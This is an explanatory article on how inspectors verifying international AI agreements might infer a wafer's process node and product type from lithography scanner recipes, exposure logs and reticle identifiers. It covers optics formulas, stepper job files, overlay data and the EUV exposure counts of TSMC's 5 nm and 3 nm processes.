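# Inferring process node and product type from lithography scanner recipes and reticle identifiers

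## How chips are printed, and what an inspector would want to know

Photolithography is the chipmaking step that uses light to transfer a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. A machine called a scanner sends light onto a patterned plate called a reticle (or photomask), projects a shrunken image of the pattern onto one small area of the wafer, then repeats this on the next area. The scanner follows a stored recipe that specifies which reticle to load, how to lay out the exposures and how much light to use. An exposure log records what the scanner did to each wafer. Each reticle has an identifier, usually a barcode, that the scanner and the factory's computers use to tell it from other reticles.

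Factories keep these records to run production and trace faults. An outsider might also use them to work out how advanced a wafer is and whether it carries AI accelerators (chips built for training and running AI models), without seeing the chip designs. Nobody appears to have published a test of that inference, so much of the case for it rests on optics and arithmetic.

Interest in scanner records comes from proposals for international agreements on AI. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that inspectors visit chip factories, or fabs, to determine the "quantity and nature of chips produced". Most of the clues they propose are coarse, such as whether the fab owns the most advanced type of scanner, how many lithography machines it has, and how large the building is. Inspectors could also examine a sample of chips partway through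 production. Machines and floor space limit what a fab could make, but scanner records are much more direct evidence of what it did make, since a fab can use its best scanners for phone processors all year.

### One layer at a time

A fab builds chips in layers on thin silicon discs called wafers, usually 300 mm across. The *Strategic report* in the 2025 annual report of ASML, the Dutch scanner maker, lists seven steps for each layer. The fab deposits a film, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and exposes the resist in the scanner. It then bakes and develops the resist, which leaves a pattern of gaps in it, and etches away the film through those gaps. It may bombard the wafer with ions to tune the silicon's electrical properties. Finally, it strips the remaining resist and starts on the next layer.

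A fab builds the transistors first and then adds the metal wiring on top of them (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023, *Introduction to AI chip making in China*). The finished wafer then typically goes to a different facility, where machines cut it into dies (the bare rectangles of silicon, one per chip) and package the good ones. According to Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, making a chip involves dozens of layers and thousands of individual steps, and takes more than three months. ASML says it can take up to six months. A working fab is therefore full of partly built wafers on any given day, and the exposure log of a wafer picked at random will probably cover only the lower layers.

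The scanner handles only one of the seven steps. Deposition, etching, implantation and much of the measuring happen in other machines with their own records. *Litho World & Commerce*, a 2023 article by a chip-industry veteran writing under the pseudonym Graphien, distinguishes two kinds of measurement that are easy to confuse. In alignment, the scanner locates the earlier pattern before exposure and lines the new one up with it. Afterwards, a separate tool measures the overlay, which is how far off the new pattern landed. If the overlay is too large, the fab strips the resist, coats the wafer again and repeats the exposure with corrections.

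A reworked layer appears twice in an exposure log, as does a layer that the fab deliberately printed in two parts, so a reader could confuse them. The reticle identifiers should usually distinguish the two cases, because rework repeats the same reticle and a split pattern uses two different ones.

Fabs split patterns because a scanner can only print lines down to a certain spacing. In the simple case, one layer takes one reticle and one exposure. When a layer's lines are too close together for that, the fab can divide them among several reticles and print them in turn, which is a form of multi-patterning. According to Graphien, the first 7 nm chips needed three or four passes through the scanner for a handful of critical layers. In a second form of multi-patterning, the fab prints coarse lines, deposits a film along their sides, and etches away the original lines. The film that remains forms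 twice as many lines at half the spacing. The scanner exposes only the coarse pattern, and only once, so someone with just the scanner's records would see nothing unusual and would underestimate how fine the layer is.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, print the most intricate layers of the most advanced chips. ASML reports that deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines still print most layers. The finest DUV machines use 193 nm light, and others in ASML's range use 248 nm or 365 nm. A leading-edge wafer's printing history is therefore spread across several types of machine, and an inspector would want the records from all of them.

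Each exposure covers one field, which ASML says can measure up to 26 by 33 mm on a standard EUV scanner. The optics shrink the reticle's image fourfold, so the pattern on the reticle can measure up to 104 by 132 mm. A 300 mm wafer has the area of about 82 full fields, though its round edge cuts some of them off. A field can contain one large die or many small ones, so a wafer can yield anywhere from a few dozen chips to thousands, according to Li. The newest EUV machines shrink the image eightfold in one direction, and IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023) gives their maximum field as 26 by 16.5 mm, half the standard size.

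### How fine a scanner can print

Chipmakers describe a repeating pattern by its pitch, the distance from one line to the next. Half of that is the half-pitch, roughly the width of one line when lines and gaps are equal. The finest half-pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The wavelength is that of the light, and the numerical aperture, or NA, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The coefficient k1 covers everything else, including the resist, the process and the way light strikes the reticle. A smaller k1 means that the fab is running the machine closer to the physical limit, which ASML gives as a k1 of 0.25.

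That limit comes from diffraction. A grating of lines splits the light passing through it into separate beams, and the finer the pitch, the wider the angle between them. The lens must capture at least two neighbouring beams to form an image of the lines. If the light arrives at a slant, one beam can enter at one edge of the lens and its neighbour at the opposite edge, which is the widest separation the lens can capture. The wavelength divided by the pitch then equals twice the aperture, so the half-pitch is 0.25 times the wavelength divided by the aperture, which means k1 is 0.25. Engineers choose the slant to suit the pattern and specify it in the recipe as the illumination setting, so it matters to an inspector too.

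For the finest DUV machines, called immersion scanners because they keep a layer of water between lens and wafer, the wavelength is 193 nm and the aperture 1.35. With k1 at 0.28:

0.28 × 193 / 1.35 = 40 nm

Graphien gives a slightly lower minimum usable k1 of 0.27, for a half-pitch of about 38 nm. This resolution limit has changed little in nearly two decades. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* page calls an aperture of 1.35 the highest in the industry, and *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007) lists the same aperture for a machine that was then new, with a resolution of 36.5 nm. Later immersion scanners have improved in other ways, including overlay. An immersion scanner's age is therefore a poor guide to the finest lines it can print in a single exposure, although better overlay makes it easier to split a layer among several exposures.

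For a standard EUV scanner the wavelength is 13.5 nm and the aperture 0.33. With k1 at 0.32:

0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 13 nm

This agrees with the resolution in ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, which also gives 8 nm for the newest machines. Their numerical aperture is 0.55, so k1 is about 0.33.

Lithography engineers mostly use the formula the other way. Graphien notes that the pattern on the reticle fixes the pitch, and the engineer solves for k1 to see how hard the exposure will be. An inspector with scanner records knows the wavelength and the aperture but hasn't seen the reticle, so the formula can give them only the minimum pitch. An immersion exposure at full aperture might have printed lines at an 80 nm pitch, or at 300 nm.

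### What "5 nm" measures

Node names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" no longer refer to any of these dimensions. Until the mid-1990s, the half-pitch of the metal wiring and the length of the transistor's gate (the part that switches the current) were about the same, and chipmakers named each generation after that length. Each generation made both about 30 percent smaller, which roughly halved the area of a transistor, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49.

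Gate length and half-pitch then diverged. *The Node Is Nonsense* (Moore, 2020) gives the example of the "130 nm" node, whose transistors had 70 nm gates. When Intel moved to a new transistor shape at "22 nm" in 2011, the gates were 26 nm long, the half-pitch was 40 nm, and the thin fins of silicon that carry the current were 8 nm wide. The names kept shrinking by habit. EDACafe (2020) quotes the roadmap's writers as saying that each node's name simply became 70 percent of the previous one, and 10, 7 and 5 follow that rule closely. Grunewald and Phenicie suggest reading "node" as "generation", as in 4G and 5G mobile networks.

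Two dimensions are more informative. Gate pitch is the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, and metal pitch is the distance between neighbouring wires in the tightest wiring layer. For "5 nm" chips, the industry roadmap that Moore cites gives a gate pitch of 48 nm and a metal pitch of 36 nm.

Even these dimensions don't correspond reliably to node names. Manufacturers have no common standard for the pitches, as All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* points out, so "2 nm" from three companies can mean three sets of dimensions. The dimensions also don't always shrink in the order the names suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives a gate pitch of 45 nm for the "3 nm" process of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, and 50 nm for Intel's newer 18A, which belongs to the "2 nm" class. The Belgian research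 institute imec puts that class at about 48 nm, the same figure the older roadmap gave for "5 nm". Someone who knew only the gate pitch could easily misjudge the node by two generations. Metal pitch distinguishes these generations better, at least on the roadmaps. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* gives a metal pitch of 22 nm for the "2 nm" node.

The k1 values below, calculated by putting the published pitches back into the formula, show which machines could have printed those pitches. Any value under 0.25 is impossible in a single exposure.

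| Pattern | Pitch | k1 on immersion (NA 1.35) | k1 on EUV (NA 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel "22 nm", metal | 80 nm | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| "5 nm", gates | 48 nm | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| "5 nm", metal | 36 nm | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| "2 nm", metal | 22 nm | 0.08 | 0.27 |

Intel's "22 nm" wiring is almost exactly at the practical limit of one immersion exposure. EUV can easily print the "5 nm" wiring, which is far beyond the limit of a single immersion exposure. Dividing it between two immersion exposures would give each a pitch of 72 nm and a k1 of 0.25. That k1 is still below what Graphien considers usable, so a fab without EUV would have to divide the wiring further or use the film-and-etch method. At "2 nm" even a standard EUV scanner is close to its limit, and IEEE expects fabs to start splitting EUV layers too.

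An inspector would have to estimate each layer's pitch from the machines, settings and number of exposures, then find which of the manufacturer's processes fits best, because they cannot look up a node in the records. The scanner model alone does not identify the node, because ASML lists one EUV model for both the 7 and 5 nm nodes, and another for the 5 and 3 nm nodes and for memory chips.

### Four different things to ask

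"What is this fab making?" bundles together several questions, and the same records can answer one of them well and another hardly at all.

Physics helps an inspector identify the process node that made a wafer. A fab that wants working chips has little freedom to choose settings that would not print the pattern, so a genuine scanner log has to be roughly consistent with the pitches on the wafer. Processing outside the scanner makes the node difficult to infer.

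The class of product on the wafer is harder to infer, and how hard depends on the classes. Memory and logic (the chips that compute) are made differently. According to IEEE, logic moves to finer patterns first, DRAM (the working memory of computers) follows some way behind, and flash storage gains capacity by stacking layers with relatively large features. The process helps much less in telling one logic product from another. Grunewald and Phenicie observe that makers of AI chips and of consumer graphics cards use the same equipment and materials, so the size and arrangement of the dies are more promising evidence. Some of what makes a chip an accelerator is also added after the wafer has been through the scanner, as when Nvidia's H100 is assembled from one processor die and stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

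To identify a particular design, such as an H100 rather than another large processor, an inspector needs a trustworthy link between a reticle identifier and a product. Optics cannot supply that link, but it might come from the fab's database, a customer's order or a declaration made in advance.

Determining whether two wafers carry the same design takes far less information than identifying the design. If both wafers went through the same set of reticles, they carry the same printed patterns, whatever the product is called. An inspector could have a laboratory take apart and identify one sample die, then use the records to extend that finding to thousands of wafers that nobody has taken apart. This method depends on each identifier staying with its reticle.

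## A stepper job file, read line by line

How much an inspector could infer depends on what the records contain. Chipmakers rarely publish theirs, but university cleanrooms publish instructions for their machines, some of which are old models from the companies that supply leading fabs. The Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) in New York State has an ASML PAS 5500/200, a stepper that uses 365 nm light. RIT's *ASML PAS 5500 Job Creation* (2020) explains how to fill in the screens to create a job, the term for a recipe on this machine.

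The stepper described in RIT's *ASML Stepper* (2022) is far from the leading edge. It has a resolution of 350 nm, shrinks the reticle's image fivefold and exposes a field of at most 22 by 22 mm. Its jobs are still a good place to start because a single job covers every printed layer of a design, up to 30, and includes the layout, reticles and exposure settings.

An inspector can rely on the entries that would ruin the wafer if they were wrong. Other entries are only labels, and the stepper would print the same wafer whatever the user typed in them.

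### Layout and labels

RIT asks users to include their own name, a project number or a class in the job name, and to put a project code in the comment field. A fab's job names might identify the product outright, but they are labels that somebody typed, so they don't prove what the product is.

The cell size is the distance the stepper moves between exposures, including the dicing streets, the narrow strips where a saw later cuts the dies apart. This entry has to be right, because neighbouring exposures overlap if it is too small and the fab wastes silicon if it is too large. An inspector can use it to work out how many exposures fit on a wafer and the maximum size of a die. It doesn't show how many dies are in each cell, since a 22 mm cell could hold one chip or a hundred.

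The next entry is the number of dies per cell in each direction. If it is accurate, dividing the cell size by it gives the size of one die plus its street. But the stepper doesn't need the true number. *ASML System Programming*, from the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) Nanofab, which has a similar ASML machine, explains that entering more than one die makes the stepper expose partial cells at the wafer's edge, where some dies still fit. It tells users to leave the number at 1 for small or oddly shaped pieces of wafer. A reticle with a hundred chips on it would still print correctly with the entry at 1, though the fab would lose some dies around the edge. A larger number is therefore informative, but a 1 doesn't show whether the cell holds one die or many.

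In a job file, an image is a rectangular part of the reticle, and the stepper uses movable blades to block light from the rest. The image has a size and, if it is off-centre, a shift. UCSB Nanofab advises making the image slightly larger than the cell for mostly opaque reticles and smaller for mostly clear ones, because the blades don't cut off the light precisely. Where users follow that advice, comparing the image and cell sizes suggests whether the reticle was mostly opaque or mostly clear. Neither size shows how fine the pattern is.

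The shift matters more, because it lets a lab put several layers on one reticle. Two layers with different patterns then have the same reticle identifier, and only the shift distinguishes them, so an inspector can't assume that every repeated identifier indicates rework. This is less of a concern in a production fab whose images fill the whole field, since the reticle has no room for a second layer.

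From the reticle identifier alone, an inspector can tell whether two exposures used the same reticle, provided that nobody has tampered with it, but not what the pattern is. RIT's stepper reads the barcode as it takes the reticle out of its carrier, and if there is no barcode, the operator types in an identifier. UCSB's users choose the string and ask the mask maker to print it. RIT's reticle for alignment marks is 45024001A226, which would mean nothing to an outsider. The example in UCSB Nanofab's *ASML JobCreator*, a program for writing job files, is "UCSB-OPC1", from which an outsider could at least guess the owner.

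Users then choose which cells receive which image. They can print several images on one layer, or drop an image from particular cells to leave room for alignment marks. The resulting wafer map shows the number of exposures but doesn't distinguish chips for sale from test patterns.

The user also chooses each layer's identifier. JobCreator's example is "Metal". The number of layers is a rough guide to how complicated the chip is, but a chip can have many coarse layers, and a job on one machine leaves out the layers that the fab printed on others.

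The alignment marks come last in the layout. RIT's stepper needs at least two and can use up to 25. Users normally print and etch them in a "zero layer" before anything else. Their positions are of very little use for identifying the node. In global alignment, the stepper measures these marks and calculates one best fit for the whole wafer. In field-by-field alignment, it measures marks beside each field, which takes longer but places the layers more accurately. A fab has little reason to spend the extra time unless a layer needs that accuracy, so the choice of method suggests how precisely the layer has to be aligned.

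### Dose and focus

For every image on every layer, the job specifies an energy, which is the dose in millijoules per square centimetre. The dose is not a reliable sign of the node, as the two university machines show. The minimum dose on RIT's stepper is 40 mJ/cm². UCSB's stepper uses 248 nm light and can print finer lines, yet its instructions recommend less than half that dose, 18 mJ/cm², for a resist called UV6.

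Much of the difference comes from the resist's chemistry. In resists like UV6, light releases an acid that drives many further reactions when the fab bakes the wafer, so they need little light. A thicker coat of resist generally needs more light. The films underneath also matter, because some light passes through the resist, reflects off them and interferes with the incoming light.

The pattern also affects the dose. In tests that Semiconductor Digest describes, isolated 300 nm lines needed a somewhat larger dose than closely packed lines of the same width. One wafer can therefore receive quite different doses on different layers, for reasons unrelated to how advanced the process is.

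Engineers usually find the right dose by trial. They expose a test wafer, raising the dose in steps in one direction and changing the focus in the other, then measure the lines and pick the best combination. According to a paper in the SPIE Digital Library, an archive of optics research, the conventional method uses the product's own reticle and wafer, which is a heavy burden for factories that make many products in small volumes. The resulting dose is specific to that reticle, resist and film stack.

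This makes dose more useful for comparing wafers than for interpreting one. If two wafers from the same fab received almost identical doses across thirty layers, they probably went through the same process, because that many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. This inference is based on how engineers set doses, and nobody seems to have tested it. Different doses are weaker evidence that the chips differ, since a fab that switched to a new resist would change its doses without changing the chip.

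The focus and tilt entries compensate for the height and slope of the wafer's surface and for quirks of the machine. They are even less useful for inferring the node.

### From sigma to pitch

The remaining settings for each image are the illumination mode, the numerical aperture and sigma. Together with the wavelength, they are the best evidence in the job of how fine a pattern is.

Sigma is the slant of the incoming light as a fraction of the steepest slant the lens can accept. At a sigma of 0 the light travels along the lens's axis, and at 1 it enters at the edge. Conventional illumination is a filled disc, and its sigma is the disc's radius. Annular illumination is a ring, with an inner and an outer sigma. Two-pole illumination, or dipole, is two small spots on opposite sides of the axis, and the relevant sigma is the distance from the axis to the centre of each spot. RIT's stepper offers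 only conventional and annular light, so the following rule applies to more capable machines.

Suppose that, of the two neighbouring beams the lens has to capture, one travels at an angle θ1 to the axis and the other at θ2 on the opposite side. The grating equation, which Ibsen's *Criteria of suitability of the 0/-1 order principle* sets out for a different optical device, relates the angles to the pitch:

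wavelength = pitch × (sin θ1 + sin θ2)

Many pairs of angles satisfy this, but an engineer printing dense lines wants the two to be equal. When the wafer is slightly too high or too low, each beam picks up an error that depends on its angle. If the angles match, so do the errors, and the lines stay sharp. Smith, in *Forbidden Pitch or Duty-Free*, accordingly recommends designing the illumination so that the two beams pass through the lens at the same distance from its centre. With equal angles, the equation becomes:

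sin θ = wavelength / (2 × pitch)

At the edge of the lens, where sigma is 1, sin θ equals the numerical aperture. At any other sigma it equals sigma times the aperture. (For immersion scanners the aperture already includes the effect of the water, and the result is the same.) So:

sigma = wavelength / (2 × pitch × aperture)

An engineer who knows the pitch uses this to place the poles. An inspector who knows the setting can turn it round:

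pitch = wavelength / (2 × sigma × aperture)

For an immersion scanner with 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35, a sigma of 0.89 gives a pitch of 193 / (2 × 0.89 × 1.35), or 80 nm. A sigma of 0.60 gives about 120 nm. This is much more informative than wavelength and aperture alone, which couldn't separate an 80 nm pitch from a 300 nm one. The inspector needs the aperture actually used, because it is adjustable. If the fab had reduced it to 1.20, a sigma of 0.89 would imply a pitch of 90 nm.

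Substituting the rule into the Rayleigh formula gives k1 = 0.25 / sigma, so only poles at the edge of the lens would reach the physical limit. Mack (2004), in *Got a Litho Question?*, puts the practical limit at about 0.28 because real poles must have some width. This corresponds to the sigma of 0.89 in the example.

The width of the poles also makes the estimate less precise. If each pole stretched from a sigma of 0.80 to 0.98, its two edges would suit pitches of 89 nm and 73 nm. An inspector could take the centre as the best guess and the edges as a rough margin of error.

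The rule works only for dense parallel lines with a single pitch. *Quantifying imaging performance bounds of extreme dipole illumination* finds that extreme two-pole light is generally optimal for one particular pitch. Most layers have several pitches, so engineers look for a setting that prints every pattern acceptably. For isolated and dense 300 nm lines, Semiconductor Digest reports a compromise that uses a ring with an inner sigma of 0.35 and an outer sigma of 0.70, which is too wide to infer a single pitch from.

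Layers with lines in both directions cause an error that is harder to notice. Mack notes that two poles can print lines in only one direction, so these layers need a different arrangement of light. Smith (2001), in *Mutually Optimizing Resolution Enhancement Techniques*, considers 150 nm lines with equal gaps, printed with 248 nm light and an aperture of 0.70. For one direction, the two-pole formula puts the poles at a sigma of 0.59. To print both directions, Smith places the light where the best regions for each direction cross, along the diagonals. Four poles there would be 0.59 from the centre both horizontally and vertically, so their distance from the axis is 0.59 × √2, or 0.83. An inspector who put 0.83 into the two-pole formula would get a pitch of about 212 nm, when the true pitch is 300 nm. Multiplying the estimate by √2 corrects it for four diagonal poles.

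Contact holes, the small openings that connect one layer to the next, are another exception. Semiconductor Digest describes ring and four-pole illumination at high sigma for closely packed contacts. These shapes make it harder to print contacts that are further apart, so engineers sometimes add light in the centre. A high sigma on a contact layer suggests that some of the holes are close together, but no simple formula gives their spacing.

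On current scanners, computed illumination shapes often replace discs, rings and poles. Even where the rule works, it gives only the pitch of the pattern in the resist. If the fab then doubles the number of lines by deposition and etching, the final pitch is half the estimate.

A cruder limit survives most of these complications. Measured in units of sigma, the two neighbouring beams are wavelength / (pitch × aperture) apart when they reach the lens. The widest gap the lens can accommodate runs from the outermost incoming light, at sigma, to the opposite edge, at 1. The finest pitch that can form an image is therefore:

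minimum pitch = wavelength / ((1 + outer sigma) × aperture)

Smith gives the same expression for the point at which the lens begins to capture the second beam. The expression doesn't depend on the shape of the illumination, so it works for rings and discs too. The values below are for an immersion scanner with a numerical aperture of 1.35 and poles treated as points.

| Sigma | Pitch by the two-pole rule | Finest pitch possible |
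|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 179 nm | 102 nm |
| 0.60 | 119 nm | 89 nm |
| 0.75 | 95 nm | 82 nm |
| 0.89 | 80 nm | 76 nm |

The estimate and the limit nearly coincide at a sigma of 0.89 but are far apart at 0.40, where the inspector knows much less. The limit is especially useful when a fab wants to hide what it is making. The fab could make a coarse layer look finer by choosing an odd setting, with some loss of quality. But it couldn't print lines at an 80 nm pitch in one exposure with a sigma of 0.40, so it would have to falsify the record to disguise a fine layer as a coarse one.

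### Recipe and exposure log

All of these entries are instructions, and a job can exist for years without anyone using it. To expose wafers on RIT's stepper, an operator defines and names a batch and picks a job and a layer. On the same screen, the operator can change the energy, focus, tilt, illumination mode, aperture and sigma. So the exposure can differ from the job in every setting relevant to pitch or dose, and only an exposure log would show the difference.

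The operator can also choose test modes that vary the dose or focus across the wafer, or skip alignment. An inspector would have to exclude these wafers before making comparisons. Fabs have legitimate reasons to run such tests, but a fab could also falsely claim that a production wafer was only a test.

Job files are easy to write, too. UCSB Nanofab's JobCreator, a Python program, writes a job as plain text, and ASML's software converts it into a file the stepper can load. One example has a cell 4 mm square, an image 3 mm square from the reticle "UCSB-OPC1", and a dose of 21. With this text format, an inspector's computer could read thousands of jobs in an afternoon, but a fab could also generate thousands of plausible jobs for wafers it never made.

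Most of RIT's entries are still used on immersion scanners. Research in the SPIE Digital Library on making one ASML immersion scanner print like another lists the aperture, inner and outer sigma, tilt and dose among the settings that engineers adjust. Nikon's published catalogue of scanner options refers throughout to recipes, reticle barcodes, alignment marks and individual exposures.

Job files have since become more detailed. RIT's job has one dose for each image on a layer. Nikon's scanners can have separate dose, focus and levelling settings for up to 255 individual exposures in one recipe, and can load some exposure conditions from separate sub-recipe files. *Exposure tool control for advanced semiconductor lithography* (Matsuyama, 2015) describes how Nikon's software creates these files. A measuring tool checks the line widths on an exposed wafer, and the software calculates the dose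 and focus errors behind any variation, then writes a sub-recipe with corrections for each field. An inspector who copied only the main recipe would miss these corrections.

Another of Nikon's options divides a field into dies so that the scanner can focus on each one. If a fab uses it, the recipe should contain a layout of the dies within the field. This layout would be better evidence than the die count in an old stepper job, because a wrong layout could put the dies out of focus. Another option swaps two reticles while the wafer stays in place, for patterns that need a double exposure. In the log, this should appear as two reticles used on one layer in a single visit to the scanner.

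On newer machines, the final settings may not exist until the wafer arrives. Nikon offers a link through which the factory's computers send corrections for each wafer. A fab described in the SPIE Digital Library creates its dose recipes when a batch of wafers reaches the scanner, using profiles it calculates in advance and manages in its process-control system. The stored recipe is then closer to a template, so an inspector needs the log or the factory system that supplied the corrections.

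A scanner and its light source together have more than 20,000 sensors and generate over 700 GB of data a day, according to another abstract in the SPIE Digital Library. An inspector needs only a small part of that: the wafer, layer, reticle, time, and settings for each exposure. Nikon offers a data-acquisition system that follows an industry standard, and a feature that shares wafer identifiers between the scanner and the machine that coats and develops the resist. For some older models, it also lists software that picks out exposures whose dose or focus errors exceeded a set limit. All of these are optional, so an inspector couldn't assume that a particular fab had them.

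### Alignment, overlay and tolerance

Overlay data are easy to misread because "overlay" can mean the corrections the scanner calculates for each field from the alignment marks, the overlay error that remains after exposure, or the tolerance, which is the largest error the fab will accept.

A scanner record should contain the alignment measurements and the corrections, but usually not the error or the tolerance. In Matsuyama's diagram of Nikon's system, exposure and alignment results come from the scanner, while overlay data come from a separate measuring tool. Software combines them to calculate new settings for the scanner.

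Fabs measure overlay errors at only a limited number of marked locations on the wafer, according to *An Augmented Regression Model for Tensors with Missing Values* (2020), a paper on predicting these errors from machine settings. Its data came from a simulation of 200 wafers, partly because real data are proprietary.

Large corrections don't necessarily mean that a large error remains. Research in the SPIE Digital Library describes bonded wafers with initial distortions of 50 to 80 nm. The scanner's alignment model reduced these to below about 15 nm, and a further recipe, with 33 correction parameters for each field, reduced nearly all of them to below about 6 nm. Someone who saw only the corrections might think the process was crude, because they were roughly ten times as large as the remaining error.

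The scanner's specification is no substitute either, although it shows what the fab could achieve under good conditions. RIT's stepper can align layers to better than 50 nm. Raaijmakers reports that the overlay error of ASML's immersion scanners fell from 3 nm in 2010 to 1.4 nm with the NXT:2000i. Finer nodes need tighter overlay, but a fab can also print coarse layers on a very accurate scanner.

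Occasionally the scanner measures the overlay error itself. In *Low Distortion Fusion Bonding using Pneumatically Warped Wafers* (2026), researchers used an NXT:2000i to read about 13,000 marks on a wafer. They compared the marks on two bonded layers with the scanner's grid, then subtracted one layer's positions from the other's to get the misalignment. An inspector should therefore check what a fab uses its scanners for before assuming that the scanner records contain no overlay errors.

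The tolerance is the hardest of these to find in scanner data. RIT's job has no entry for it, and the scanner can expose a wafer without it. Fabs use the tolerance to decide whether to accept or rework the wafer, so they presumably keep it with the measuring tool or in the process-control system. Some fabs combine much of this information. One system described in the SPIE Digital Library stores line-width measurements, overlay results and scanner logs in a single database. If a fab has such a database, an inspector would do better to ask for it than for the scanner's files alone, because it would show the settings and the measured result for the same wafers.

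## A 5 nm-class logic wafer printed with EUV

TSMC started mass production of its 5 nm process, N5, in 2020, and has used versions of it to make Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell AI accelerators. Accelerators are now moving to finer processes. AMD's MI350 has 3 nm compute dies, and *TSMC to Lead Rivals at 2-nm Node, Analysts Say* (Patterson, 2026) reports that analysts expect Nvidia, AMD and the large cloud companies to be among the first customers for 2 nm. As of July 2026, though, the first 2 nm-class products weren't AI data-centre chips, according to TechInsights' *Intel 18A vs Samsung SF2 vs TSMC N2* (2026). An inspector looking for accelerators today would want to recognise at least the 5 nm and 3 nm families.

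Recognising the process isn't enough to identify the chip. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* lists both Apple's A14 phone processor and its M1 Max laptop processor among TSMC's N5 chips. The narrower question is whether a 5 nm wafer's scanner records differ from those of a 7 nm or 3 nm wafer.

### Four generations side by side

TSMC sells several versions of each generation. N6 is a 7 nm process that uses EUV for a few layers, and N3B and N3E are the two main 3 nm processes.

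| Process | Gate pitch | Tightest metal pitch | EUV exposures | Total masks | On-product overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 57 nm | 40 nm | none | more than N5 | 3.5 nm |
| N6 | 57 nm (inferred) | 40 nm (inferred) | up to 5 (estimate) | 80–85 (estimate) | 3.5 nm |
| N5 | 51 nm | 28 nm | up to 14 | 81 | 2.4 nm |
| N3B | 45 nm | no figure | 25 (estimate) | about 90 (estimate) | 1.7 nm |
| N3E | 48 nm | 23 nm | 19 (estimate) | no figure | 1.7 nm |
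| N2 | 48 nm (roadmap) | 22 nm (roadmap) | over 20 (forecast) | no figure | 1.4 nm |

The N7 and N5 pitches come from Angstronomics, which measured N5's gate pitch on microscope images of Apple's A15. The N6 pitches are inferred from TSMC's statement that a design moved from N7 to N6 can keep the same die size. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) gives the 3 nm pitches. The 2 nm row uses imec's roadmap for the 2 nm class because, as Jones (2025) complains in *IEDM 2025*, TSMC's technical paper contained no pitches.

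N5 also shows how much a real process can differ from a roadmap. TSMC spaced its gates slightly further apart than the industry roadmap's 48 nm, and its tightest wires much closer together than the roadmap's 36 nm.

Gate pitch is an even worse guide to the node than the roadmaps suggested, because it also varies within a single process. Chip designers build circuits from a library of standard blocks, and N5 has a dense library and a faster one. Angstronomics puts the faster library's gate pitch at 57 nm, the same as N7's dense library, and notes that the H100's average transistor density is close to what the faster library would give. A 5 nm accelerator could well have the same gate pitch as a 7 nm phone chip, although the density match doesn't prove that the H100 mostly uses the faster library. Metal pitch falls with each generation in the table, although the last step is tiny.

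The mask totals hardly help identify the node. TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC* (2020) gives a total of 81 masks for N5, which is several fewer than 7 nm needed, according to SemiWiki. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* explains that the total fell because one EUV mask can replace four or five others. The other totals are estimates from an investor blog, Silicon Matter's *ASML debunks peak litho narrative* (2024). They seem to include some layers that need no mask, and the blog's components for 3 nm add up to at most 85, although it states a total of about 90.

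The overlay column mixes design requirements with scanner capabilities. The 7 and 5 nm values are the requirements that ASML was designing for, as reported in *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* (Shilov, 2018). A 7 nm chip could tolerate 3.5 nm of error on the finished product, so the scanner had to stay within 2.5 nm. For 5 nm, the limits were 2.4 nm on the product and 1.9 nm for the scanner. The 3 and 2 nm values are what ASML says its NXE:3600D and NXE:3800E scanners can support, taken from *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) and matched to the nodes that ASML sells those machines for.

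ASML also specifies matched-machine overlay, which it tests by printing onto reference wafers that already carry an etched pattern. The limit is 1.5 nm for the NXE:3400C, 1.1 nm for the 3600D and 0.9 nm for the 3800E. An inspector can look up these limits by model number, but, as with older scanners, they show only what the fab could achieve.

### Counting EUV exposures

The number of EUV exposures is the best single clue in the table. Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology* gives up to four EUV layers for N7+, another 7 nm process, and up to 14 for N5. It quotes ASML's chief executive at the time as expecting more than 20 for N3. SemiWiki reports that at 5 nm, EUV took over many of the masks for contacts, the vias that connect wiring layers, the wires themselves, and the cuts that divide long lines into shorter ones.

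The 3 nm counts are outside estimates, but ASML's own figures make them more believable. *Business model and capital allocation strategy* (Dassen, 2024) puts the average for advanced logic at 19 to 21 EUV exposures in 2025. ASML is well placed to know because it is the only company that sells EUV scanners.

If these figures are roughly right, the gap is wide between 7 and 5 nm, narrower between 5 and 3 nm, and very small between N3E and N2.

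An inspector would have to use the same counting method as the published figures. WikiChip Fuse counts exposures in its 3 nm estimates, so a layer split between two EUV reticles counts twice. This double patterning accounts for most of the difference between the N3B and N3E counts. TSMC said that three critical layers no longer needed double patterning in N3E, and WikiChip Fuse infers that this removed six exposures, because each layer has both lines and vias. Counting distinct reticles used on EUV machines gives the right total without including rework, provided that no reticle holds more than one layer.

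ASML's forecasts count exposures differently. Dassen expects advanced logic to reach 25 to 30 exposures by 2030, but he counts each exposure on a High-NA machine (the newest type, with a numerical aperture of 0.55) as two. A wafer with five High-NA exposures and 18 others would count as 28 but have only 23 log entries. The number of log entries could therefore stay almost flat for several generations while the patterns become finer.

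Unfinished wafers are a more immediate problem, because a 3 nm wafer that has had 14 of its 19 EUV exposures has the same count as a finished 5 nm wafer. Wiring gets coarser toward the upper layers, so a long run of DUV exposures after the last EUV one suggests that the EUV work is over. It is safer to count exposures only on wafers that have finished lithography, or to ask for the planned sequence of layers and check it against finished wafers.

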